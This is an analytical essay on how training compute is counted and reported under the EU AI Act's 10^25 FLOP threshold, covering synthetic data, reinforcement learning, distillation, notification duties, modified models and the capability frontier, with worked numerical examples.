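Some of the 12 trillion tokens are synthetic. To produce them, the company ran an older model with 400 billion parameters and generated 2 trillion tokens, of which it kept the best 200 billion and never published any. Generation needs only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token:

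2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the line, so the model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. If the discarded samples had not counted, generation would have added only 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP and the total would have been 8.8 × 10^24, below the line.

Small changes in the facts would bring the total back below 10^25 FLOP without changing the model's capabilities. If the company had written off the first 500 billion tokens as a failed experiment, the total would be 9.8 × 10^24. If it had published the synthetic data, the total would be 8.6 × 10^24, assuming that the exclusion for public data also covers rejected samples.

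### What the 30% margin does

Under paragraph 123 of the European Commission's guidelines, providers may use an estimate that, in their best judgement, is accurate within 30% of the reported figure. The margin is there because compute is hard to estimate precisely, especially before training is complete. Providers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The draft guidelines were stricter in form, as they presumed an approximation valid if it changed the result by less than 5%. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two versions, lists the specified error margin among the notable changes.

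The company in the example reported a total of 1.02 × 10^25, so the actual figure could be anywhere from about 7.2 × 10^24 to 1.33 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the actual figure could be on either side of the 10^25 line.

A provider compares its best estimate with 10^25, because the margin does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. If the estimate is lower than 10^25, the provider still has to monitor its compute as training continues. A careful provider that estimates 9.7 × 10^24 could have used 1.26 × 10^25, and its estimate would still be within the margin. The Act's presumption depends on the compute actually used, so the provider would have to notify the Commission once it discovered the difference.

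I think the 30% margin covers imprecise measurement of what counts, not deliberate omissions. If the company in the example ignored its synthetic data, it would report 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the actual total would be only about 19% higher. That is within the margin, but a company that knows it left out 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP is not giving its best judgement. Proving this from outside could be difficult because compute thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

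Honest estimates of the same model's training compute may differ by more than the 30% margin allows. Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and architecture-based estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by an average factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Two estimates of the same total can both be within the margin only if the higher is at most about 1.86 times the lower (1.3 divided by 0.7). The guidelines let a provider choose either method and do not require it to check one against the other.

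### How the JRC study would count

Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla, who wrote the study, belonged to the JRC's pool of experts, which had 15 members and worked from September 2024 to June 2025. They reviewed research on how compute relates to capability, derived a general test and tried it on particular techniques. They acknowledge that much of their guidance draws on limited data and informal conversations with company employees, because few developers publish details of their training.

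The first of three proposed rules is inclusion by default. All computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the final model counts, and a provider may exclude only computation that does not. In doubtful cases, computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates model-specific inputs that depend on the model's current state.

The second rule requires both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate, and uses their average to determine whether a model crosses the 10^25 line. The main text prescribes a geometric mean, but the study's annex prescribes a harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. With estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, so the choice of mean could determine whether a model crosses the line.

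Under the third rule, a provider does not have to keep detailed track of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them.

Despite its name, the default of inclusion is narrower than the Commission's general rule, because it covers only direct contributions, while the Commission's rule covers any contribution. The following table compares the results.

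| Computation | Guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to the final model's parameters | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, with discarded samples | Excluded if other models could reuse the data |
| Training a distillation parent | Excluded | Excluded, but the parent's forward passes count |
| Training auxiliary models | Excluded | Usually excluded, but counts if the two models train each other |
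| Existing models combined into a mixture of experts | Compute of all of them | Compute of the largest only |
| Failed experiments | Excluded | Excluded |

The biggest disagreement is over synthetic data. Erben and colleagues treat reusable synthetic data like a dataset written by people, whose production nobody counts in FLOP. They also want to treat a company that generates its own data the same as one that buys it. Under their approach, the 120-billion-parameter model stays at 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if the synthetic data counted in principle, it would make up only about 16% of the total and fall under the 20% rule.

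The experts' position is simpler to administer, but the Commission had less freedom than they did. Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in the compute total, as the study notes, and guidelines that ignored it would have been easy to challenge in court.

The study's example of auxiliary models comes from Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. It was trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. Several models answer a set of prompts, another model grades the answers, and the developer pairs better answers with worse ones. A frozen copy of the model then calculates how likely it is to give each answer, and training adjusts the main model relative to those likelihoods.

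The compute used to produce the prompts, answers and grades is not counted because they could serve any model, but the frozen copy's calculations count because they are useful only for this one. Erben and colleagues estimate about 5 × 10^20 FLOP for the training and the frozen copy together, compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 for the original model, yet the average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Counting such steps more strictly would barely change any total, and the total would still be a poor measure of what they added to the model's capabilities.

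The Commission's rule for mixtures of experts is better than the study's. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP, the study would count 10^25 FLOP and the guidelines would count 10^26. The study's reason is that combining models mostly reuses abilities they already have. But the study concedes that a developer could hide compute this way, and it suggests a stricter rule only if evidence of abuse appears.

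### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers use it heavily to improve reasoning. Producing the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them.

The study's extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. Searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the resulting move took about 10^11, so parameter updates were only about 0.2% of the compute. Erben and colleagues count the search as well, because it depended on the system's skill at that moment and the resulting positions would have been much less useful for training a different model. AlphaGo Zero is not a general-purpose model, but the same reasoning applies to a language model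 that learns from its own attempts.

The final annex never mentions reinforcement learning by name, which is a serious gap given how much developers rely on it. Providers have to work out how to count it from the general rule and the paragraph on synthetic data. Attempts that a model generates for its own training are private synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them should count, even for attempts that are rejected. If a dense model generates eight attempts of equal length for each one it trains on, every training token requires 16 FLOP per parameter for generation and 6 for the update. A provider that applied 6 × P × D to this phase would report little more than a quarter of the actual compute.

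The annex excludes the compute used to train reward models but does not mention the forward passes in which they score attempts. Those passes contribute to the final model, so they probably count under the general rule. Excluding the training compute is reasonable while reward models are small, and it spares providers from tracing the history of every tool they use. The exclusion is harder to justify when the reward model is very large.

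How much this matters depends on the share of compute used for reinforcement learning. The AI Office assumed in its draft that pre-training still accounted for the vast majority of compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1 came after pre-training, and write that they would not have expected such a shift a year earlier. With the same split, a model whose pre-training used 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the line.

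### Distillation as a way under the line

The distillation exclusion lets a developer train a parent model with far more than 10^25 FLOP, transfer much of its ability to a student and count only the student's share of the compute. This is a gap, but counting the parent's training would have worse effects. Every student of a parent trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would be above the line, even a billion-parameter model that runs on a phone and is far less capable than the most advanced models. Many developers also distil other companies' models and do not know how much compute was used to train them.

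The exclusion covers only the parent's training, not the compute used to run the parent for the student's training. Suppose a student with 30 billion parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If a dense parent with 400 billion parameters generates 1 trillion of those tokens, its forward passes add 8 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 3.5 × 10^24. But in some forms of distillation, the student learns from the parent's predictions for every token. The parent then has to process all 15 trillion tokens, which adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and puts the student over the 10^25 line even with the parent's training excluded. This is not explicit in the annex, but it follows from the general rule.

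The European Commission takes a broad view of a model's lifecycle, partly because distillation makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins (paragraph 23). On that view, a smaller model that a company distils from its own flagship could share the flagship's classification regardless of its own compute count. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) gives a similar interpretation for the basic duties, and attributes the original model's compute to distilled variants.

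As a counting rule, that is hard to reconcile with paragraph 122, which excludes the parent's training "whether or not" the parent is the model in question. Read literally, those words could even exclude a model's own pre-training when the developer later trains the model further on its own outputs. The Commission presumably meant only that nobody should count the same training twice. A student that starts from random parameters and has its own large training run looks more like a new model, while a lightly compressed copy looks like the parent. The guidelines do not settle the cases in between.

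For a student of another company's model, the remaining safeguard is designation, which helps only after someone has noticed how capable the student is.

### Computation at the time of use

A model can also improve without further training if it uses more computation on each question. It can reason for longer, produce many answers from which a program selects the best, or run inside scaffolding, which is software that gives it tools and lets it work in repeated steps. None of this computation counts towards 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office's draft expressly excluded methods that improve capabilities at the time of use, with scaffolding as its example. The final annex drops that sentence, but the result is the same because Article 51(2) concerns computation used for training and recital 111 covers only what happens before deployment.

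Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, considers the use of extra inference compute in place of training compute the clearest loophole in compute thresholds. He suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and a hundredfold saving is unlikely to hold for every kind of task. But it is hard to dispute that extra inference compute can reduce the training a capability requires, and a provider could use it to stay below the line without breaking any counting rule.

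There are still good reasons to leave this compute out of the total. A provider cannot know before release how much of it customers will use. The amount also varies from one question to the next, so a model would have no single figure. Popular models would accumulate compute simply by having many users. Erben and colleagues also argue that downstream companies adopt these techniques and that a rule for model developers should not cover them. This argument is less convincing where the developer itself sells a mode that reasons for longer.

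Compute used to generate outputs counts toward the 10^25 line when it is part of training. Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason at length, and the long attempts it generates during that training count. Erben and colleagues also include search and repeated sampling when they are part of training. A developer that generates a thousand attempts at a problem to train on the best one should count them all, but not the attempts it generates for customers after release.

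## When a provider must notify, and when a modified model counts

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will cross it. The two weeks usually begin before the model crosses the threshold, because developers plan their compute before training starts.

Under paragraph 31 of the European Commission's guidelines, the provider therefore estimates the cumulative compute the model will take before starting the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider notifies the Commission without delay and within the two-week limit. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to track the model's actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if the forecast rises above the threshold.

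The guidelines may require a provider to notify with less certainty than the Act does. Article 52 of the Act refers to the point when it "becomes known" that a model will meet the requirement, while paragraph 31 of the guidelines says that a provider may have to notify when it can reasonably foresee that this is "reasonably likely". The instructions that follow compare only the provider's estimate with the threshold, so a developer that expects to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP can wait and monitor, even if it knows that its estimate could be 30% out and the model could therefore exceed the threshold.

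In their JRC study, Erben and colleagues propose that the duty to notify should arise when a provider commits resources to pre-training. They add that the rules need to make clearer what counts as reasonable certainty that a model will exceed the threshold. Their trigger could come months before the Commission's, for instance if a company reserves a data centre long before the run. It would also be easier to check afterwards, since a contract for computing capacity is dated and it is harder to establish when a manager knew something.

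The timing matters more as clusters grow. With 100,000 H100 chips at half their peak speed, a model passes 10^25 FLOP in about two and a half days. A company that made its estimate just before such a run and took the full two weeks to notify the Commission would do so well after the model had passed the threshold. The additional duties for models with systemic risk start when the model meets the legal condition, whether or not the company has notified the Commission.

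### Models below the line

In its published answers of 2026, the European Commission says that providers of models below 10^25 FLOP "are not expected to notify" unless the Commission has designated the model. This covers even a 6 × 10^24 FLOP model that matches the leaders on every benchmark, although the legal condition is capability and not compute. A footnote in the guidelines leads to the same result, because until a delegated act adds other benchmarks, it recognises only two triggers: crossing 10^25 FLOP and heavily modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

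The AI Office also describes the duty more loosely in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, which says providers must notify "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models". This wording is closer to the Act's definition, but the more specific answer on compute is the safer guide to what the office expects.

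### What the notification contains

The provider has to show that the model meets the requirement. Under paragraph 32 of the European Commission's guidelines, the provider reports its compute estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it made the estimate, including any approximations it used where it lacked precise information. It can submit arguments against classification at the same time.

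Two significant figures are enough for an estimate that may be wrong by 30%, but near the threshold, rounding can hide whether the total exceeds it. The company in the earlier example, with a total of 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, would report 1.0 × 10^25, which appears not to exceed the threshold. Its description of the method therefore has to show that the unrounded total does.

Providers submit the notification through EU SEND, a platform for secure document exchange, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They use the same platform for incident reports and requests for reassessment.

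When the rules took effect, companies that had already trained, were training or were planning to train a model with systemic risk for later release had until 16 August 2025 to notify. The European Commission accepted that some providers would need longer for the more complex duties, but called notification straightforward and expected it "without any further delay".

### One model from pre-training onwards

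To add up a model's compute, a provider must know where one model ends and the next begins. Developers commonly train a large base model, release it, and keep improving it for a year or more while selling the results under new names. Paragraph 23 of the European Commission's guidelines treats all of this as a single model, whose lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, is part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release.

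The draft guidelines took the opposite approach. The Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explained that a provider's changes to its own model would have produced a distinct model if they used more than a third of the compute needed to presume that a model is general-purpose. At the draft's threshold, that was only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A large developer could have passed that figure with a routine update, and each time it would have had to document a new model.

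The European Commission's 2026 answers explain the choice more fully than the guidelines do. Providers make many small changes and some large ones after release, and it is hard to say which are big enough to create a new model. For legal certainty, the Commission therefore treats every version that the same provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model "for now". Erben and colleagues also noted that frequent updates, particularly in OpenAI's model family, blur the difference between new models and modified versions.

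On this reading, a provider that has notified the Commission of a model has no reason to notify again for each release, but its other duties continue after release. It must keep the technical documentation up to date and assess systemic risks continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. If it trains the model on new data, it must also update the public summary of training content every six months, or sooner after a significant change, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on that summary.

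### A total that keeps growing

If all later training counts toward the same model, its compute total can only go up. For example, a provider might release a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then improve it with two rounds of reinforcement learning that use 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP each. The first round brings the total to 9.2 × 10^24, and the second brings it to 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold. The provider has to notify the Commission once it plans the second round, perhaps a year after the model went on sale.

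The guidelines extend monitoring to a model's whole lifecycle without discussing the words "prior to deployment" in recital 111. A provider could reasonably argue that those words exclude training done after a model's release. But providers also train each updated version before customers get it, and if later training didn't count, a provider could release a weak early version and do most of the training afterwards.

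Compute is harder to count when a model branches. A provider might turn the same 8 × 10^24 FLOP base into three specialised versions, for programming, medicine and translation, using another 1 × 10^24 FLOP on each. Each version has then had 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training, but the total, counting the base once, is 1.1 × 10^25. The guidelines treat the three as one model and have no rule for adding up parallel branches. Counting each branch separately makes more sense, because the compute used on the medical version did not contribute to the programming version, but a literal reading of paragraph 23 suggests adding them together.

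The single-model approach is also the basis for letting a provider update an older model without losing the grace period until August 2027. When the guidelines came out, Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) said that they only partly addressed this point and that it remained unresolved. The European Commission has since largely settled it by saying in its answers that the grace period may still apply to a "release" happening now.

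Outsiders often cannot tell whether a modified model counts. The Commission acknowledges that determining this may require non-public details of the training process, and a product's name or version number does not settle the question. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which of their models already have to comply and to document the reasons.

The guidelines refer to a "large" pre-training run but give no figure that would separate a new run from further development of an existing model. For example, a company could take its base model from early 2025 and continue pre-training it on new data with twice the original compute. This could count as a new large pre-training run because it builds general capabilities on a large amount of data, or as further development because it starts from the old parameters. A company that wants to avoid a deadline will prefer the second interpretation.

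### When someone else modifies the model

Different rules apply when someone other than the original provider modifies a model. Recital 97 says that a company may modify or fine-tune a model into a new one, but the Act does not say when that makes the company a provider. The European Commission generally considers the company a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion in paragraph 63 is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

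The one-third rule keeps the 10^25 FLOP threshold from applying to almost everyone who works with a large open model. The compute used to produce a model's parameters counts towards the total of any model built on them, so a company that spent a few hundred euros fine-tuning a 4 × 10^25 FLOP model would have a model above the threshold. The rule first determines whether that company counts as a provider at all.

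If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, paragraph 64 substitutes a third of the relevant legal or indicative threshold. The table gives examples.

| Original model | Original compute | Modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| With systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Without systemic risk | 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
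| Without systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

If the compute used to train the 4 × 10^25 FLOP model is unknown and can't be estimated, the threshold for a modifier is four times lower. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP on its modification is then above the threshold, but it would be well below it if the original developer had published its compute. The modifier's duties therefore depend on another company's disclosure policy. An estimate will often be possible, though. For Llama 3.1 405B, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the published size and token count, and the threshold is a third of that.

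The Commission set the threshold as a share of the original model's training compute because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a bigger model. For a dense model whose parameters all get further training, compute is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. P stays the same, so a third of the original compute corresponds to roughly a third of the original data, or about 5 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. Under a fixed threshold, a company could have retrained a small model almost completely without reaching it, while a modest update to a huge model would have exceeded it.

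The Commission acknowledges that few companies modify models on that scale and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". If the original model has no systemic risk, the modifier's documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification. If the original does have systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and carry out the full set of evaluations and safeguards.

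Under the one-third test, a model can cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold without anyone having to notify. Suppose the original model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. If another company adds 4 × 10^24, it passes the one-third test and becomes a provider, and it has to notify because the combined total is 1.3 × 10^25. If it adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the company is not a provider and the original developer did not do the additional training. A chain of companies that each add 30% could take the total much higher without any of them becoming a provider.

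It can also be unclear who modified a model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without handing over its parameters. According to a footnote in the guidelines, control over the parameters may be an important factor in deciding whether such a change is the customer's or the original provider's.

### How lawyers received the rule

Law firms have mostly read the one-third figure as softer than the Commission's publicity suggests. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats significant change as the core test and the figure as a rule of thumb, and Technology's Legal Edge expects a case-by-case assessment in which passing a third generally creates a presumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines is firmer, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the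 original compute. The Stack summarised the guidelines similarly.

The lawyers' reading fits the guidelines better, since paragraph 63 calls the criterion indicative. If a company's small fine-tuning run gives a model a dangerous new skill, the company has no duties as a provider under the FAQ's wording, but the Commission could still find the change significant under the guidelines' wording.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines say who is responsible for a modification that stays below the threshold. The Commission justifies imposing duties on those who modify a model heavily by arguing that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how they change the systemic risk. Presumably, then, the original provider is supposed to foresee the effects of smaller changes and plan for them, which is a lot to ask of a company that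 has released its model for anyone to download. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes "federated compliance" for modified models, which would divide the work between the companies involved.

Clifford Chance also saw a problem with older models. It concluded that if a third party significantly changes a model from before August 2025, the rules should apply to the third party for the modified model, although it expected difficulties in practice. Meanwhile, the original provider can put far more compute into the same model and still have until 2027 to comply, as long as it does not start a new large pre-training run. This favours the original provider, which is better able to comply.

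The Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, which collects lessons from practice, calls the duties of general-purpose model providers manageable. That is fair for the documentation, but less so for a full systemic-risk assessment by a company that did not build the original model.

### Judging modifications by behaviour

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), one of the JRC studies, proposes measuring how far a modified model's behaviour differs from the original's. Its opening example is a provider that develops a new version of its own model. Under the guidelines, that version can count as a new model only if there is a new large pre-training run.

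Their preferred method scores each model in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the absolute differences between the original model's scores and the modified model's. Suppose the original scores 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 4.5. A first modification raises the first score by 0.3 and the third by 0.2, a distance of 0.5. A second raises the first three scores by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, a distance of 0.7. The final model is 1.2 away from the original. If the regulator set the threshold at 1.0, the two modifications together would make a new model, although neither would do so alone. The method therefore captures the combined effect of successive modifications that change scores in the same direction, which solves a problem that the one-third rule leaves open.

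The other direct method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a measure called CAPA, or chance-adjusted probability agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models pick the same option. Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach by chance. If observed agreement is 0.8 and expected agreement is 0.6, κ is 0.5. A κ of 1 means the models always make the same choice with certainty, and a κ near 0 means they agree about as often as independent models would. A regulator would treat the modified model as new if κ fell below a set level.

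The two methods can give different results. A modified model may get different questions right while its overall abilities stay the same, or it may match the original up to a certain difficulty but do much better on the hardest questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by the breadth of what they can do.

For systemic risk, that preference has a serious drawback. The study acknowledges that a profile would miss a model that had improved at only a few specific tasks, and mentions fine-tuning for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear expertise as a change that could alter a model's risk. Such a model might have almost the same profile as the original. Comparing answers on a benchmark for that subject would be more likely to reveal the change, but only if the regulator thought to test for it. The study leaves a possible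 remedy, adding measures of how a model tends to behave, to future work.

Direct testing is also slow and expensive, and it can start only once the modified model exists, whereas a company can check the one-third rule while it is still drawing up its budget. The study therefore includes a second approach, which predicts behavioural change from quantities such as compute or the amount of training data. The Commission's rule is a proxy of that kind, but the study recommends experiments to establish how well a proxy predicts behavioural change before anyone relies on it. The guidelines cite no such experiments and say only that the one-third figure rests on an "expectation" that a modification of that size will cause a significant change.

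Pacchiardi and colleagues also leave their own thresholds blank, explaining that these are a policy choice and need data they did not have. They doubt that original providers can plan for smaller modifications, because that would require a way to put limits on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. They knew of no such technique and were sceptical that one would arrive soon.

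## How the guidance links compute to the capability frontier

Providers notify the European Commission when a model has crossed the 10^25 FLOP line or soon will. But the legal condition is that the model matches the most advanced ones, which a compute total alone cannot show. The Commission links compute to this condition in paragraphs 38 and 39 of its guidelines. Both paragraphs are in the part on how providers contest classification, but they affect what the 10^25 figure means for everyone.

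### A standard that rises with the leading models

Under paragraph 38, the Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". A model that would have qualified in 2023 might not qualify if a company trained it today.

The Commission also equates having high-impact capabilities with being "amongst" the most advanced models. That suggests a leading group, so a provider cannot avoid classification just by naming one rival that does better. The guidelines do not give the size of the group, but a JRC study by Erben and colleagues recommends using compute thresholds to pick out the top 10 to 20 models.

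A year before the guidelines, Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, interpreted Article 3(64) as referring to a set of models that changes over time. They argue that if the legislature had meant the frontier on a particular date, such as the day the Act entered into force, it would have named that date for legal certainty. Lennart Heim later co-wrote the JRC study.

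The drawback of this reading is that a model can be dangerous without being near the frontier. If a 2024 model could help someone build a biological weapon, a 2026 model of equal ability could too. The case for a moving standard is that society may have learned to cope with the older abilities, and a regulator with limited staff probably learns most from the newest models. Erben and colleagues leave open whether thresholds should help regulators anticipate new capabilities or capture every model at a given level of capability. Paragraph 38 commits the Commission to something close to the first option. Designation can cover only some of the models this leaves out, because it requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the leading models. A model that has fallen behind would presumably need a very large number of users, or some other source of impact, to qualify.

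The reference to evolving risks in paragraph 38 is harder to find in the Act, since Article 3(64) compares capabilities only with other capabilities. In answers from 2024, the European Commission gave "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models" as a reason why classification might change. Paragraph 38 probably expresses the same idea, that an ability becomes less dangerous once people can defend against it. A provider could try to argue this, but a court would have to read a good deal into the definition to accept it.

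### Judged at the time of notification

The Commission compares the model with the leading models at the time the provider notifies, which is often before training begins. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, frontier compute grows about 2.2-fold during a six-month training run. The Commission therefore compares the new model with weaker models than those available at its release, which makes it harder for the provider to show that the model is not among the leaders.

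A provider can only forecast the capabilities of its own unfinished model, while the definition compares them with capabilities "recorded" in other models. Rivals' stronger unreleased models presumably do not count, because Article 3(63) excludes models still in research and development.

The guidelines allow later reassessment only if the Commission has designated a model. A model classified as having systemic risk because of its compute apparently keeps that classification after others overtake it. That fits poorly with the 2024 answers, in which the Commission wrote that the set of models with systemic risk "may change over time".

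### What compute counts for

Under paragraph 39 of the guidelines, compute also serves as evidence. When the European Commission assesses whether a model is among the most advanced, it considers how strongly the model's training compute indicates that it is, including how far the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It also considers anything else relevant to the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including benchmark scores. The guidelines assign no weights to these factors.

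So a fixed number triggers the presumption, and a moving standard decides whether the presumption is right. That leaves four possible situations:

| Training compute | Among the most advanced models | Not among them |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | The presumption applies and is correct | The presumption applies until the provider rebuts it |
| 10^25 FLOP or less | No presumption, although the model meets the legal definition | No presumption, and additional duties only after designation |

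The 10^25 FLOP presumption works well as long as most models either exceed the threshold and have high-impact capabilities, or fall below it and lack them. As training runs grow, more models exceed the threshold without having high-impact capabilities. As training becomes more efficient, more models reach those capabilities while staying below the threshold.

### A model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company notifies the Commission of a model with an estimated total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate is 20% above the threshold, but the guidelines allow a 30% error in the estimate. The actual total could therefore be as low as 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

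According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The figure is uncertain because Epoch AI based it on vague public statements by xAI and assumptions about how much xAI scaled up from Grok 3. It may also be out of date. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a guess of about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026. The table compares the company's model with the largest run at different dates, using Epoch AI's estimates for the first three rows.

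| Date | Largest run with an estimate | Compute | 1.2 × 10^25 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 57% |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 24% |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.6% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.4% |
| 2026 | Forum guess | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.9% |

In 2023 the company would have been one of a handful in the world to train on that scale. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that had probably used at least 10^25 FLOP, with numerical estimates for 25 of them. Only five of those 25 used less than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP: Aramco's Metabrain, Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, Mistral Large and Pangu Ultra.

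At half their peak speed, H100 chips would need about 6.7 million chip-hours to train the company's model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million, at a cost of $490 million. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest site at the time could complete that many runs in a month. According to Epoch AI, the largest known site now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If all of it could work on one model at half its peak speed, it would pass 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in about four and a half hours.

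The compute total is therefore almost no evidence that the model is among the most advanced. But the presumption applies exactly as it would to a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The company must notify the Commission, take on the additional duties and produce evidence if it disagrees. The two cases differ in how much weight the Commission gives the compute figure once the company contests the presumption.

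The low figure also does not prove that the model is weak, because the company may have better data or training methods than xAI. The Commission would have to look at the model's expected results to find out.

Paragraph 39 measures how far a model's training compute is from a fixed threshold, which becomes less informative as the largest training runs grow. Twice the threshold was about level with GPT-4's compute in March 2023, but today it is 4% of Grok 4's. Forty times the threshold is still strong evidence, but the guidelines do not specify where between two and forty times the evidence becomes strong. The first half of the paragraph, on how far compute is "indicative" of a place among the leaders, allows the Commission to compare a model with the largest current runs. Giving that comparison more weight than the distance from 10^25 would be sensible.

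Providers may find the comparison hard to make, because developers rarely publish their compute. The Commission receives an estimate with every compute-based notification, so it probably has better data on recent models than any outsider. A provider arguing that its model is small by current standards has to rely on estimates like Epoch AI's.

### What the Commission has said the figure stands for

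The official explanations of the 10^25 FLOP threshold have changed since the legislature agreed on the Act. Privacy-Web's *Hoe worden AI-modellen voor algemene doeleinden gereguleerd*, which appears to be a translated copy of the Commission's 2023 answers, treats models above the threshold as posing systemic risk because models trained with more compute tend to be more powerful. This makes compute both the test for systemic risk and a proxy for capability.

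The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) instead starts from capability and ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. The Commission explained that the Act set an initial threshold "to capture the most advanced models". It might update the figure so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models", or add further thresholds. This is the clearest statement of purpose in any of the answers, and it makes the threshold a tool for finding the frontier. The same answers also refer to models "below the threshold reflecting the state of the art", as if 10^25 FLOP and the state of the art were the same thing, which was already hard to justify by 2024.

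The July 2025 guidelines describe the 10^25 FLOP threshold in more than one way. In paragraph 5, the European Commission writes that models above it "are presumed to be general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". This omits an intermediate step, because Article 51(2) presumes only that such models have high-impact capabilities, and the classification follows from those capabilities. In paragraph 28, the Commission describes compute as a "relevant metric" for identifying high-impact capabilities. It is most direct about the limits of compute in paragraph 16, where it calls compute an imperfect proxy for both generality and capabilities, although that paragraph concerns the lower criterion of 10^23 FLOP.

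The European Commission's current answers put the number first again, with the label "compute threshold condition". Under that label, the Commission starts with capability and then mentions the presumption, but it goes on to write that the threshold "suggests" the model could have a significant impact on the EU market through its reach or its harmful effects. Training compute does not directly measure reach, which depends on how many people use a model. The Commission does not use the word "proxy" in these answers. It also writes that it "must" adjust the threshold when necessary, whereas in 2024 it wrote "may". The newer wording is closer to Article 51(3), under which the Commission "shall" act.

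These texts tend to treat compute as the test when they tell providers what to do, but as a proxy for capability when they give reasons. This helps a company that wants to know whether to send a notification. It is less helpful to a company with a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which could easily conclude from the current answers that exceeding the threshold settles the matter.

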